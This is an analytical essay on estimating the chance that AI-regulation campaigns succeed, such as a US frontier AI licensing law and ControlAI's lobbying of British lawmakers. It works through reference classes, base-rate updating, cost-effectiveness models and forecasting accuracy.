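AI's legislative record is too short to forecast from, so a donor has to use success rates from other issues. The choice of issues matters a great deal because the same campaign can look promising or nearly hopeless depending on which past cases it is compared with, and a donor cannot tell from statistics alone which comparison is right.

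### The reference class problem

The Center for AI Policy wanted a federal law that would require companies to get a licence before developing frontier AI. A campaign for such a law belongs to at least four classes.

| What the campaign is | Past cases | Success rate | Why the rate may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill in Congress | Measures that could become law, 2023–2024 | 1.7% | Most bills have no serious campaign behind them |
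| A large demand | 50CAN's large goals for state education | 22% | 50CAN scored itself, and schools are an old subject of law |
| A proposal for a new agency | Famous American regulators and a few failures | No usable rate | The cases are hand-picked |
| A binding rule for a new technology | 16 American and European cases, over ten years | 19%, but none of the eight American cases | The cases are few and well known |

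Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects the main accounts of probability, although it is usually thought to trouble only people who define probability as a frequency. He includes versions of the view that a probability is a degree of belief. A donor who starts from beliefs instead of frequencies still has to decide which evidence should shape them.

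Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, the licensing law has one chance of passing given that it is a bill in Congress and another given that it is a large demand, but no single chance overall. This removes the apparent contradiction between 1.7 and 22 percent, but the donor still has to decide which figure to act on.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The cases that belong to all the classes are too few to meet that standard, because hardly any past campaigns sought a new American agency to license a new technology. Success rates for the broader classes don't determine the rate for these cases. Suppose that 10 of 40 large demands succeeded, that 8 of 12 proposals with the president's support succeeded, and that four proposals belong to both groups. All four could have succeeded,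 or all four could have failed, without changing either total, so $P(S \mid \text{large and supported})$ could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent even when $P(S \mid \text{large})$ and $P(S \mid \text{supported})$ are known.

Choosing a reference class is easier for people who make many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025). A car insurer, for example, gets thousands of results every year and can use them to find which ways of grouping drivers best predict claims. The paper accepts that statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case. A foundation with hundreds of policy grants could learn something from its own results, but a donor with one campaign has to choose the class by judgement.

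Past cases should be compared with AI on the factors that make a law more or less likely to pass. An education campaign with a similar governor, similar opponents and an equally ambitious demand may be a better precedent than nuclear power, even though nuclear power, like AI, is dangerous and technically difficult.

### ControlAI and eight other British campaigns

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to escape human control. In December 2024 its staff began briefing British lawmakers one at a time and asking them to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The statement also calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. With about three policy advisers, ControlAI collected 125 signatures in 16 months, 93 from members of the Westminster Parliament and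 32 from members of devolved legislatures such as Scotland's.

In a 2026 post on the EA Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's record with those of eight other British campaigns and concluded that its outreach was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history. Four of the nine campaigns asked members of Parliament to back a particular policy and kept a comparable count. The rates below are calculated from the post's figures.

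| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatories per year | Per staff member per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 31 | No law yet |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill, from 2020 | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 | No law yet |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU, from 2011 | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 | Referendum in 2016 |
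| The Big Ask, for a climate law, from 2005 | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI's speed is impressive for a group that started without contacts in Parliament, but its lead disappears if only members of the House of Commons (MPs) are counted. About half of its Westminster signatories sat in the unelected House of Lords, so it recruited about 35 MPs per year. Zero Hour recruited about as many, and the People's Pledge recruited 87 per year. ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour in efficiency also disappears if Zero Hour had one person working on Parliament instead of two.

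The remaining comparisons are looser. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, has spent 40 years building membership of parliamentary groups, so its yearly average is a poor guide to how fast it could have collected signatures for a new statement. The easiest supporters probably sign first, which raises a young campaign's average relative to an old one's.

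The post describes all eight comparison campaigns as well known and relatively successful. The absence of slow and forgotten campaigns makes the test of speed harder for ControlAI. It also means the comparison can't show how often a campaign that quickly collects 100 signatures goes on to change the law.

The table gives little evidence that signatures predict laws. Zero Hour has almost three times as many as the People's Pledge had, but only the People's Pledge got what it asked for. Widespread hostility to the EU also helped it, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their party leaders to vote for a referendum. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that many campaigns stall between winning support in Parliament and changing the law, and that some signatories might have reached the same views without a briefing.

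ControlAI reports that about half of the lawmakers it briefs then support its campaign. Nobody knows how many would have supported it without a meeting, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting about human extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who decline.

ControlAI also had an advantage that the post leaves off its list. The statement asks Britain to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation, a promise from the governing Labour Party's manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed it was asking the government to do what it had said it would do. The post classes the statement as demanding to sign and says ControlAI had none of the advantages the other campaigns began with.

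The post discloses a conflict of interest. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They published their figures and invited criticism, so readers can check the arithmetic. The comparison isn't enough to support their conclusion that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, because it measures neither the cost of a law nor the chance of getting one.

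ControlAI has since moved from collecting signatures to proposing legislation. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill based on ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development and use of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government declined, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

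This was a private member's bill, one introduced by a member of Parliament who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Animal Ask attributes the failure of all such bills in its Australian sample to strict party discipline, which Britain shares. ControlAI's campaign is one of the best on record at recruiting supporters, but it sought to pass a bill without government support, and such attempts almost always fail.

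The campaign may still influence what the government does. In March 2026, a group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. The amendment was drafted with ControlAI's input. In October, the government proposed adding its own clause to the bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. ControlAI may have contributed to the government's proposal, but so may recent cyberattacks and warnings from the government's own experts.

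### The case that AI is easier to govern

Many campaigns fail because nobody in power takes up their issue. Advocates of AI regulation no longer have that problem in Britain. In November 2026 Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control. He set up and chairs a cabinet committee on AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that public support for controls is high.

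Frontier AI also has few developers, so a licensing law would put its main costs on perhaps a dozen companies instead of many thousands of households, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

Some leaders of AI companies are asking for rules. Ahmed reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has called for "robust safeguards" and a new US-led regulatory regime. Tobacco companies and patent medicine makers did not ask for regulation. Even DuPont's late and qualified support helped produce the ozone treaty.

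The published research may also make advocacy look harder than it is. Animal Ask points out that studies of lobbying concentrate on the US federal government and on controversial issues, where theory suggests lobbying is least effective. A campaign in a state legislature could do better than those studies imply.

Having a small number of developers also has disadvantages. A dozen rich companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than thousands of small ones. AI developers are also concentrated in the United States and China, which limits what other countries can achieve. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, made that argument in December when he rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

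Executives' support for regulation may also be weaker than it sounds. Calling for regulation in general commits a company to nothing, and OpenAI opposed a specific bill, California's SB 1047. If the companies that ask for rules mostly lobby against the bills that would impose them, their requests are no reason to raise the forecast.

Britain is a good test of the optimistic view because it has a worried prime minister, a large government majority and a manifesto promise. If it still has no binding rules for frontier developers by the next general election, due by August 2029, concern at the top of government will have proved much less useful than optimists expect.

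### The case that AI is harder to govern

Legislatures are slow compared with AI development. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and many of the famous American regulators took far longer to establish. A 19 percent chance of binding rules within ten years should not reassure someone who expects dangerous models within three years. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

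The committee also stressed that frontier AI serves many purposes. A limit on embryo research affects a few laboratories, but hospitals, banks and armies all use the same AI models. A broad AI law could therefore unite many industries against it, as the American consumer agency did in the 1970s. The committee's report identifies ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to stop a dangerous system. Each is another provision for opponents to attack. (Advocates can reduce this problem by regulating only the developers of the largest models, as the American state laws do.)

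Governments also fear falling behind their rivals. Reynolds told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and plans to seek that agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027 (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). If ministers keep to that order, a campaign for a British AI law will have to overcome the obstacles to an international agreement as well as those to an ordinary law.

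The industry is also well placed to make its case. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI policy between British ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry accounted for 314 of 350 meetings. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because ControlAI mostly sought out ordinary members of Parliament rather than ministers. Ministers also have reasons unrelated to safety rules to meet AI companies.

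The record so far counts somewhat against this view. State AI bills have passed at close to the normal rate, and California regulated frontier developers even though many are based there.

The threat of losing access to new models also looks smaller than Reynolds suggests. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, compared with the United States. The EU has an AI Act and Britain does not, yet the gap is only four percentage points, and the EU's other technology laws may explain some of it. The newer requirements for frontier models could have a larger effect. But if companies keep releasing their best models in places with binding rules, and other governments copy those rules, rivalry is a weaker obstacle than it appears.

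### The case that context matters too much for rates to help

Frank Baumgartner, whose study of 98 lobbying issues supplies several of the most useful rates, doubts that anyone can forecast a particular policy change. In a 2020 Sentience Institute interview, *Frank Baumgartner of UNC-Chapel Hill on policy dynamics, lobbying, and issue framing*, he said that many causes of policy change interact rapidly, which makes exact predictions impossible. He compared this to climate science, where researchers understand how hurricanes form but would be puzzled if asked for the wind speed at a particular place three and a half years from now.

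His example of nuclear power shows how a success rate can go out of date. In the 1950s Americans were enthusiastic about nuclear power, and officials assumed that scientists would solve the waste problem by about 1980. Opinion turned sharply in the late 1960s. A forecast based on the number of successful campaigns against nuclear plants up to 1965 would have badly underestimated how many would succeed in the next decade.

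AI politics can change even faster. In September 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described efforts to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States. Pinsent Masons thought the American bill was unlikely to make progress, partly because Republicans controlled Congress. Two months later, voters gave Democrats both chambers. The bill may still fail, but one of the main reasons to expect that will be gone in January.

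The political scientist Robert Salisbury went further than Baumgartner, according to Animal Ask. He thought asking which groups have the most influence made as little sense as asking who is the most influential US senator, because the answer depends on the issue, the year and who else is involved. If he is right, an average over 98 issues doesn't describe any particular issue.

But the comparison with climate science also supports the use of rates. A climate scientist can say how often it rains in London in November, which helps someone planning a November wedding there, even though they can't say whether it will rain on a given day three years from now. A base rate helps a donor in the same way. Baumgartner accepts much of this. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that several signs of change appearing together should raise one's confidence that change is coming. He also said that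 he and his colleagues had chosen the 98 issues carefully so that they could generalise from them.

His objection is stronger against precise forecasts than against rough ones. Forecasters can draw on thousands of past November days in London, but on almost no past campaigns to license a powerful new technology. A donor who hears "22 percent" should therefore treat it as a starting estimate that the next election could change.

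Researchers could use the AI bills that state legislatures consider in 2027 to test how much base rates help forecasters who already know the details of a bill. One group of forecasters would start from past passage rates and adjust them for each bill, while another would see only the bills' details. If the first group's forecasts were clearly more accurate, that would be evidence against the view that base rates mislead. If they were no more accurate, donors would have little reason to collect base rates.

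## How can the record be turned into a probability?

Suppose a group asks a donor for $10 million to campaign for a federal law requiring companies to get a government licence before releasing a frontier AI model. The campaign would run from December 2026 to December 2030. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that no US agency has the authority to license AI models, so Congress would have to pass a law granting it.

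Past success rates range from under 2 percent to 49 percent, depending on which cases one counts. The donor can combine a broad rate with the record of a few cases closer to AI governance, rather than pick a single rate.

### Updating a broad rate with closer cases

The donor first expresses the broad rate as a number of imaginary past cases, with $a$ successes and $b$ failures. The donor then looks for $n$ real cases that resemble the campaign more closely, and counts their successes, $s$. The estimate is

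$$p = \frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

The estimate is the number of successes, real and imaginary, divided by the total number of cases, real and imaginary. It lies between the broad rate and the rate for the closer cases, nearer to whichever contributes more cases to the total.

For example, 50CAN won 22 percent of its large education goals, so ten imaginary cases at that rate count as 2.2 successes and 7.8 failures. The closer cases could be the eight American technologies in the coded table, none of which got binding national rules within ten years. Adding these eight to the ten imaginary cases gives 2.2 successes in 18 cases, so the estimated chance of a licensing law is about 12 percent.

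The table shows the same calculation with other starting rates and other counts of closer cases. The 5 percent rate is for bills in a typical Congress, and the 49 percent rate is for all of 50CAN's goals.

| Closer cases | Starting from 5% | Starting from 22% | Starting from 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American technologies, 0 of 8 | 3% | 12% | 27% |
| The same, if one had succeeded, 1 of 8 | 8% | 18% | 33% |
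| American and European technologies, 3 of 16 | 13% | 20% | 30% |

The middle row applies if the American crop permits of 1987 count as binding rules. Counting them this way adds about six percentage points to every estimate. The choice of starting rate matters more, since it moves the estimate by at least 17 points in every row.

The best single estimate is probably 12 percent, because licensing is a large demand and Congress would have to approve it. But 18 cases, ten of them imaginary, can't support much precision. The same method gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between roughly 3 and 27 percent, assuming the donor has chosen the right cases.

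The number of imaginary cases is a judgment about how far the donor trusts the broad rate, and the data don't determine it. Ten gives the broad rate slightly more weight than the eight real cases. Using two would lower the estimate from 12 percent to 4 percent, and using 50 would raise it to 19 percent. A donor who thinks school reform has little in common with AI licensing should choose a small number.

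The technology cases also had ten years to succeed, while this campaign has four. This doesn't affect the American cases, since none succeeded in either period. Of the three European successes, only the data protection law of 1995 came within four years of the technology's first use. Counting one success in 16 instead of three lowers the figure in the bottom row from 20 percent to 12 percent.

### Adding what the donor knows about the bill

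The 12 percent figure leaves out recent events in Congress. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December there were three serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create the licensing system that the campaign wants. The other two are a revised FRONTIER Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

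The donor can account for this news by adjusting the odds. An estimate of 12 percent means odds of 12 to 88. If serious bills are twice as likely to appear before a successful campaign as before an unsuccessful one, the odds double to 24 to 88, a probability of about 21 percent.

The factor of two is a guess, and there are reasons to lower it. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which removes a reason for AI companies to support them. A Republican president can also veto any bill until January 2029, halfway through the campaign. Donors who have just read about an exciting new bill tend to overestimate the factor, so the calculations below keep the 12 percent.

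### What $10 million buys

To work, an enacted law must also be enforced, survive and reduce harm. If each of these has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier stages succeeded, an enacted law works about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). The chance of getting a licensing law that works is then about 6 percent.

Most of that 6 percent might exist without the donor. Suppose that the campaign raises the chance of enactment by two percentage points, from 10 to 12 percent. With a half chance that the law works, the $10 million buys one percentage point of success:

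$$0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$$

At this price, a donor who funded 100 separate campaigns of this kind would spend $1 billion and expect one working law that would not otherwise exist. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm the law would prevent.

The starting rate took the most work to estimate, but this last calculation doesn't use it, because the two-point gain is an assumption. The starting rate matters if the gain depends on how promising the cause is. Going from 10 to 12 percent raises the odds by about 23 percent. If the campaign raised the odds by the same proportion in better or worse conditions, it would lift a 2.5 percent chance of enactment by only half a point, to about 3 percent, but a 29 percent chance by more than four points, to about 33 percent.

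The next table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Points of success per $10 million | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign's effect on the chance of enactment | 0.05 points | 2 points | 13 points | 0.025 to 6.5 | 260 |
| Chance of enactment with the campaign | 3% | 12% | 33% | 0.3 to 2.2 | 8 |
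| Cost of the campaign | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million | 0.5 to 2 | 4 |
| Chance that an enacted law works | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.5 to 1.5 | 3 |

The campaign's effect matters most to the answer by far. Its range comes from estimates for energy and climate lobbying, which may be poor guides to a safety campaign. But even a range from half a point to five points would change the answer tenfold, more than any other row. A donor with time for more research should therefore study what the campaign would add, for example by asking legislators' staff what they would do without it.

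The base rate still sets a limit, since a campaign with a 3 percent chance of success can't have added more than three points.

### Lerner's model and a critic

Lerner's 2020 review of lobbying includes a more elaborate model of the same kind that covers policies in general. It draws each input at random from a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. In the model, lobbying for a policy costs between $20,000 and $10 million and raises its chance of adoption by 0 to 5 percentage points. The policy saves between 1 and 100 million years of healthy life. In a tenth of cases, the lobbyists are wrong about the policy and it does harm instead.

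The median result was $879 per year of healthy life, which would make lobbying look fairly promising, but the 95 percent range ran from minus $157,632 to almost $28 million. Most of this spread comes from the benefit of the policy, which ranges over a factor of 100 million, compared with 500 for the cost.

A negative cost means the donor paid to make people worse off. Negative costs rank below the cheapest success, so the more often lobbying does harm, the lower the median cost and the better lobbying looks. Lerner noticed that reducing the risk of harm raised the cost, and called this counterintuitive. Dividing the average benefit by the average cost would avoid the problem, but with a range this wide, the average depends almost entirely on a few enormous successes.

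A researcher at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, objected that the model treats every policy alike, even though Lerner's own review had stressed that success depends on context. The researcher also objected that the model treats spending and the chance of success as independent, although lobbyists presumably spend more where the money helps more.

Lerner called the criticism fair, but disagreed with the researcher about how a link between spending and success would affect the range of results. The researcher thought it would narrow the range, while Lerner thought it would widen it, citing the formula for the variance of two numbers multiplied together. The researcher was right in this case, because cost per unit of success is calculated by dividing. If a $1 million campaign gains one point and a $10 million campaign gains five, they cost $1 million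 and $2 million per point. If the gains are swapped, they cost $200,000 and $10 million per point.

The researcher recommended separate models for different situations, such as promoting a new idea, using a policy window or defending an existing law. Separate models could change the donor's decision about the licensing campaign. Suppose the two-point gain is the average of a ten-point gain if a window opens, which has a 20 percent chance, and no gain if it doesn't. The donor could spend $2 million to keep a group ready and the other $8 million only if the window opens. The expected cost would fall from $10 million to $3.6 million for the same expected gain, as long as the group loses nothing by waiting for the larger sum.

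### Asking experts and forecasters instead

Most people planning campaigns rely on one researcher's intuition, which Animal Ask regards as little better than a wild guess. Experts in a policy area know the people and the details, but few have a record of tested predictions, and Animal Ask found them reluctant to give exact probabilities. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, are more willing to give exact probabilities but know less about the people and the details.

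*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of expert judgement. It reports the views of 24 experts in the United States, who were questioned in January and February 2025. The experts thought comprehensive federal action on catastrophic AI risks unlikely within five to ten years. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on developers as the least promising of 11 approaches, and grew more doubtful about most approaches over the three rounds of questions.

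This is bad news for a licensing campaign, but "unlikely" could mean 2 percent or 20, so nobody can say later how accurate the experts were. Illinois made outside audits compulsory about 17 months after the last round, but that doesn't prove the experts wrong, because they rated how promising audits were without giving odds that a particular state would adopt them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer panel that avoids this problem by asking AI experts, superforecasters and the public for numerical forecasts over three years.

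Forecasting websites publish probabilities for closely related questions. The closest to the licensing example is Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), which covers frontier AI before 2028. Its 72 forecasters put the chance at 10 percent. At a steady yearly rate, that would be about 15 percent over four years, close to the 12 percent from past cases. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the forecasters may have started from similar base rates.

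Other forecasters disagree. On Manifold, where people bet play money, a market listed in *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* gave a 49 percent chance that the US would require a licence to develop frontier models by 2028. A licence requirement is a kind of veto, so the two figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for differences in wording and for news since 2025.

Forecasts also change quickly. In August 2025, the chance of compulsory federal safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 was 35 percent, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). By November it was 25 percent, according to a list in Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). In the comments on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, an automated trader raised its estimate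 for 2026 from 12 to 45 percent after reports that the White House was studying a system for vetting new models. The 820 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave the same question 21 percent that summer.

A measure weaker than a licensing law could count as a yes for all these questions except the one about licences. For the 2026 question, for instance, an executive order that imposed a single new safety requirement would be enough. A donor who wants a forecast of licensing should write the question carefully and pay a panel to answer it. Averaging several forecasts usually improves accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86 percent of the winning AI systems in an autumn 2025 tournament combined more than one forecast. AI forecasting systems could make a panel much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are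 Here* reports that in a recent Metaculus tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third.

### Testing the method

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

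At least one forecast on AI legislation already has a result. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, a crowd estimated the chance of a federal law with binding rules on AI before 2026. No such law passed. The crowd's final forecast was 1 percent, which scored 0.0001. Judging by the changes shown in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, its forecast on 1 May 2025 was about 4 percent, which would have scored 0.0016.

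These scores are excellent, but the question was easy. The method based on past cases would have done just as well, since 12 percent over four years is about 3 percent per year, and someone who said the chance was zero would have beaten everyone. Final forecasts also make a panel look more skilled than it is, because by December it is obvious that Congress has run out of time. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows a crowd giving 3 percent to a ban on state AI rules. The question opened on 6 June and the figure hadn't changed in a month, so the crowd had probably already seen the Senate vote the ban down on 1 July.

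A better test would compare several methods on the same questions, including some where the answer is yes. For example, the test could use ten bills, one of which passes.

| Method | Forecast for the bill that passes | Forecast for each of the others | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing passes | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Use the base rate | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Adjust the base rate with useful details | 40% | 5% | 0.04 |
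| Adjust the base rate with misleading details | 5% | 15% | 0.11 |

Predicting that every bill will fail scores almost as well as using the base rate, so a low error score alone doesn't show that a method works. A useful method has to improve on the base rate by adjusting for the details of each bill.

The state AI bills of 2027 would supply enough questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that recalibrating AI systems' forecasts improved their scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, so real differences between methods may be about that small. If the gap between two methods typically varies by 0.1 from bill to bill, telling a difference of 0.016 from chance would take about 150 bills, or more if many of them were copies of one another. The organisers should collect all the forecasts early in the session and keep them secret, as Metaculus hides professionals' forecasts from the AI systems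 competing with them.

Forecasters can also make predictions about the later stages. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asked whether a court would block any part of California's frontier AI law. Forecasts on a few dozen similar questions about different laws would give the donor a better estimate of the chance that a law survives than an assumed 80 percent.

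The outcome of the licensing campaign alone can't show much about which forecast is better. If Congress has passed no licensing law by December 2030, a forecast of 3 percent will get a Brier score of 0.001 and a forecast of 33 percent will get 0.11 (lower is better), but both forecasts imply that failure is more likely than success.
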